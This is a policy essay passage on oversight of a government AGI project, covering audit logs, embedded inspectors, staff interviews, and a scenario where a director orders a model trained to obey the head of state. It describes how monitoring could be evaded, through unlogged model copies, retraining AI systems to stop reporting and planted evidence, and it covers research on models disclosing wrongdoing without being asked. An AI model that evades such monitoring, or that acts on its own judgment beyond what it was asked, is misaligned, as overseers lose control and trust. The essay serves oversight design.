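Logs could show staff what AI systems do while nobody is watching. Forethought points out that AI systems also write out their reasoning, which helps auditors, although they are leaving more of it unwritten. If the logs were federal records, destroying them would be illegal, but that status would not give engineers a right to read them. Staff would need a separate right to search the records of how the project trains its models and how its leaders use them.

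Storage would cost little. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping a month of the data that passes through a large model adds roughly 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Their underlying figures imply that keeping it for ten years would add about 2%.

Letting staff search the logs poses a greater risk to secrecy, because the logs might contain the names of foreign agents or plans for a cyberattack, and a spy on the staff could search them too. Software could hide those details from staff while inspectors kept access to the full text. The project would also need a record of who searched for what, to catch spies. Inspectors should keep that record, since a director could use it to find out which engineers had begun to suspect something.

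Staff would need AI tools to find the important parts of the logs. Forethought proposes that software flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or something like the secret surveillance court. Because the project's own model might be loyal to the director, inspectors could use another company's model instead. They could test it by planting invented cases of misuse in the logs and counting how many it finds, though this would only measure how well it detects the kinds of misuse they had thought of.

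If the project sent each log entry to the inspectors as soon as it was created, a director could not delete it later without leaving a mismatch with the inspectors' records. It would be easier for the director to run a copy of the model on computers that kept no logs. Baker and colleagues describe a possible defence, in which meters measure the power that AI chips use and verifiers compare it with the work the project has declared. A secret training run would leave a large unexplained gap, but a few hundred questions about a senator would use far too little power to notice.

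### Inspectors inside the building

Staff who find something in the logs need someone outside the project to tell. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a close precedent, because it puts inspectors inside a secret programme. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, puts its workforce at about 110, with resident inspectors at five of the ten sites. The inspectors observe operations every day and write weekly reports, which the board publishes. By law, the department and its contractors must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it needs. The board can't give orders, but the energy secretary must answer its recommendations in writing.

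Employees and contractors can take safety concerns to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board investigated workers' allegations about Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, and in October 2025 it identified 19 ways to improve safety there. So a small body of inspectors can act on reports from people doing secret work without publishing the secrets.

But the board's experience also shows how leaders can weaken inspectors without changing the law. In a letter to Congress in July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) wrote that the department had cooperated fully for most of three decades but had explicitly denied eight requests for access in the past six months. Officials shut the board's staff out of a regular safety call, withdrew one series of reports because it contained "pre-decisional" information, and redacted others. Because of these problems,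 the board could not review electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current. In November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board's access to the Nevada nuclear site was still incomplete.

Meanwhile, the board was down to one of its five members by late October 2025, and it needs three for a quorum, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). In an April letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained that some officials were citing the lost quorum as the reason the department had not answered requests, although the department's duty to cooperate did not depend on a quorum.

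An AGI project's director could use the same methods, calling the logs pre-decisional or taking months to answer a letter. Inspectors would be in a stronger position if the law gave them a permanent connection to the logs. To block them, the director would then have to cut the connection, which is much easier to notice than a failure to reply.

The inspectors would also need to keep working during a budget dispute. In a letter about a lapse in funding, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported that some weapons contractors had continued significant work with little day-to-day federal oversight. AI systems could likewise keep working with no people present, unless the law suspended reserved decisions until the inspectors returned.

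The safety board is part of the executive branch, which may be acceptable for nuclear accidents but is poorly suited to misuse by a president. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that executive agencies have good reason to check a model for hidden loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but not for loyalty to themselves. Companies may not resist officials either, because the government buys their products, controls export licences for chips and enforces competition law. They may shape a model to suit officials without being asked.

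The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office or a similarly independent new body. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government uses, and would report to Congress and publish what it could. It could also employ an AGI project's resident inspectors. Its staff would give foreign governments more people to bribe, and anyone with enough access to check a model might also be able to alter it, so they should work on copies that they can't put back into use. A president could still refuse them entry, and a congressional majority friendly to the president could cut their budget.

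### Interviews for everyone

Harris and Harris propose regular contact between engineers and overseers, which would spare engineers from having to ask for a meeting. Baker and colleagues explain in more detail how such contact could stay private in a harder case, where one country checks another and the employer's own government may be hiding a violation. Encrypted messages would not protect an employee who is on camera or whose computer has a back door, so the employer would have to periodically send its relevant staff to a building that the verifier has secured. All visits would last equally long, so that their length would not reveal who had something to report.

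During the visit, employees can check what their employer has declared about their own work, such as the code it used in training. In one version, the employee reads the declarations on a computer while a representative of each side supervises without seeing the screen. An engineer who wrote code for one model and finds it declared under another can report the mismatch without knowing what it conceals, so the method suits compartmentalised work unusually well. The two sides also agree in advance which questions the verifier may ask, and staff can tell their employer if the verifier presses them for trade secrets.

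In a national project, the resident inspectors would take the verifier's place. Twenty minutes a fortnight for each of 50 staff would take less than half a percent of their working time. The director might leave awkward people off the list, so inspectors should compare it with the payroll and the names in the logs.

Baker and colleagues concede that an employer could defeat the interviews if all its accomplices were loyal and nobody else knew enough to notice. Automation makes both conditions easier to meet. It also weakens anonymity, because a report that follows five equal visits, rather than 50, leaves the director with only five suspects.

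### AI systems that report wrongdoing

AI systems do the work in an automated project, so they would be the first to encounter most misuse. Some models already try to report it. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests called WhistleBench to measure how often. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests as counting cases where a model discloses something outside the conversation without being asked. The model might email an official, a journalist or an internal authority, or save incriminating messages somewhere it isn't supposed to. Agrawal and colleagues found that rates varied widely between model families, and that instructions to act morally raised them.

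Slavkovik and colleagues argue that AI systems sometimes have a duty to report severe wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them. They reject "random snitching" and propose that a system report first to internal compliance staff, then to an independent auditor, then to a regulator, skipping the first stage if the matter is urgent. Someone would check that each report was coherent and consistent with reliable evidence. In a state AGI project the compliance staff may work for the person accused, so reports about leaders should go directly to the resident inspectors.

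False reports from a project's AI systems could overwhelm inspectors. If the systems carried out a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, inspectors would receive 100 false reports daily. Someone who wanted to disrupt the project could also feed the systems forged evidence. Inspectors should treat a model's report as a reason to check the logs, not as proof.

A director could also train AI systems to stop reporting. Baker and colleagues suggest that this would require people, who might report it themselves. That protection weakens if the director can give the job to an AI system. But that system would still tend to report the order unless the director had found a way around this, so the best chance of catching the change is before the first model that doesn't report exists. The project should therefore treat any change to reporting behaviour as a reserved decision.

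### Fifty people and one order

Suppose a project has 50 human staff, and AI systems do nearly all the research and engineering. Suppose also that Congress has made it illegal to train a model to carry out a person's unlawful orders, and that six inspectors from a body that answers to Congress are based in the building.

| Team | People | Main job | What it could notice about a loyal model |
|---|---|---|---|
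| Data | 12 | Check examples that AI systems write | Examples in which the model obeys illegal orders |
| Training | 10 | Supervise training runs | A run whose purpose doesn't match its description |
| Testing | 12 | Examine weights, data and behaviour | Obedience to one person's illegal requests |
| Release | 8 | Control copies of the model and access to it | A request to use it before testing ends |
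| Records | 8 | Maintain logs and search tools | Missing logs or unexplained computing |

Each of the five team heads holds a key, and a large training run needs all five keys. Changing whom the model obeys also needs a judge's approval. All staff can search the logs, and five staff members visit the inspectors each working day, so everyone goes once a fortnight.

On Monday night the director tells the project's AI system to train the next model to always obey the head of state, and calls this a continuity-of-command measure. The system could report the order, but suppose it accepts that description and writes 40,000 training examples by morning. In 200 of them, or 0.5%, the model helps the head of state do something illegal. The log-reading tool misclassifies these as ordinary military discipline and flags nothing.

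The data team now has to approve the examples. If its members read 60 chosen at random, they have a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the 200. If each of the 12 members reads a different 50, the chance is about 95%. That takes most of the day, even on runs where nothing is wrong. Someone finds an example in which the model helps to break into a judge's email, and a search for similar ones turns up dozens, so the head of the team refuses to sign.

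In a project with five loyal staff, the run would already have started. Here the director first insists that government lawyers have approved it, then dismisses the head of the data team on Wednesday morning. The deputy can't use the key for 30 days, and the dismissal is reported to the congressional committees. By now ten people know about the examples. Ten of the 50 staff are due to visit the inspectors on Wednesday and Thursday, so there is about a 92% chance that at least one visitor will be someone who knows. That person still has to decide to speak, but doesn't have to ask for a meeting or smuggle out a document.

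An engineer tells an inspector which examples to look at. The inspector finds them in the copied logs, along with the director's instruction, so the report to Congress doesn't need to mention the engineer. The committees can question the director in a closed hearing, and if the director applies for approval, the judge will know what the run is for.

The director could try to move the work to another data centre. That would require a copy of the current model, which the release team controls, and would use enough electricity to show up on the meters, if they cover the new site. The president could help by sending the inspectors home, declaring that the statute doesn't bind the commander-in-chief, and ordering the release team to hand over the model. The eight people on that team would know what they were being asked to do, and the order would fail only if they refused or someone with power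 over the president stopped it in time.
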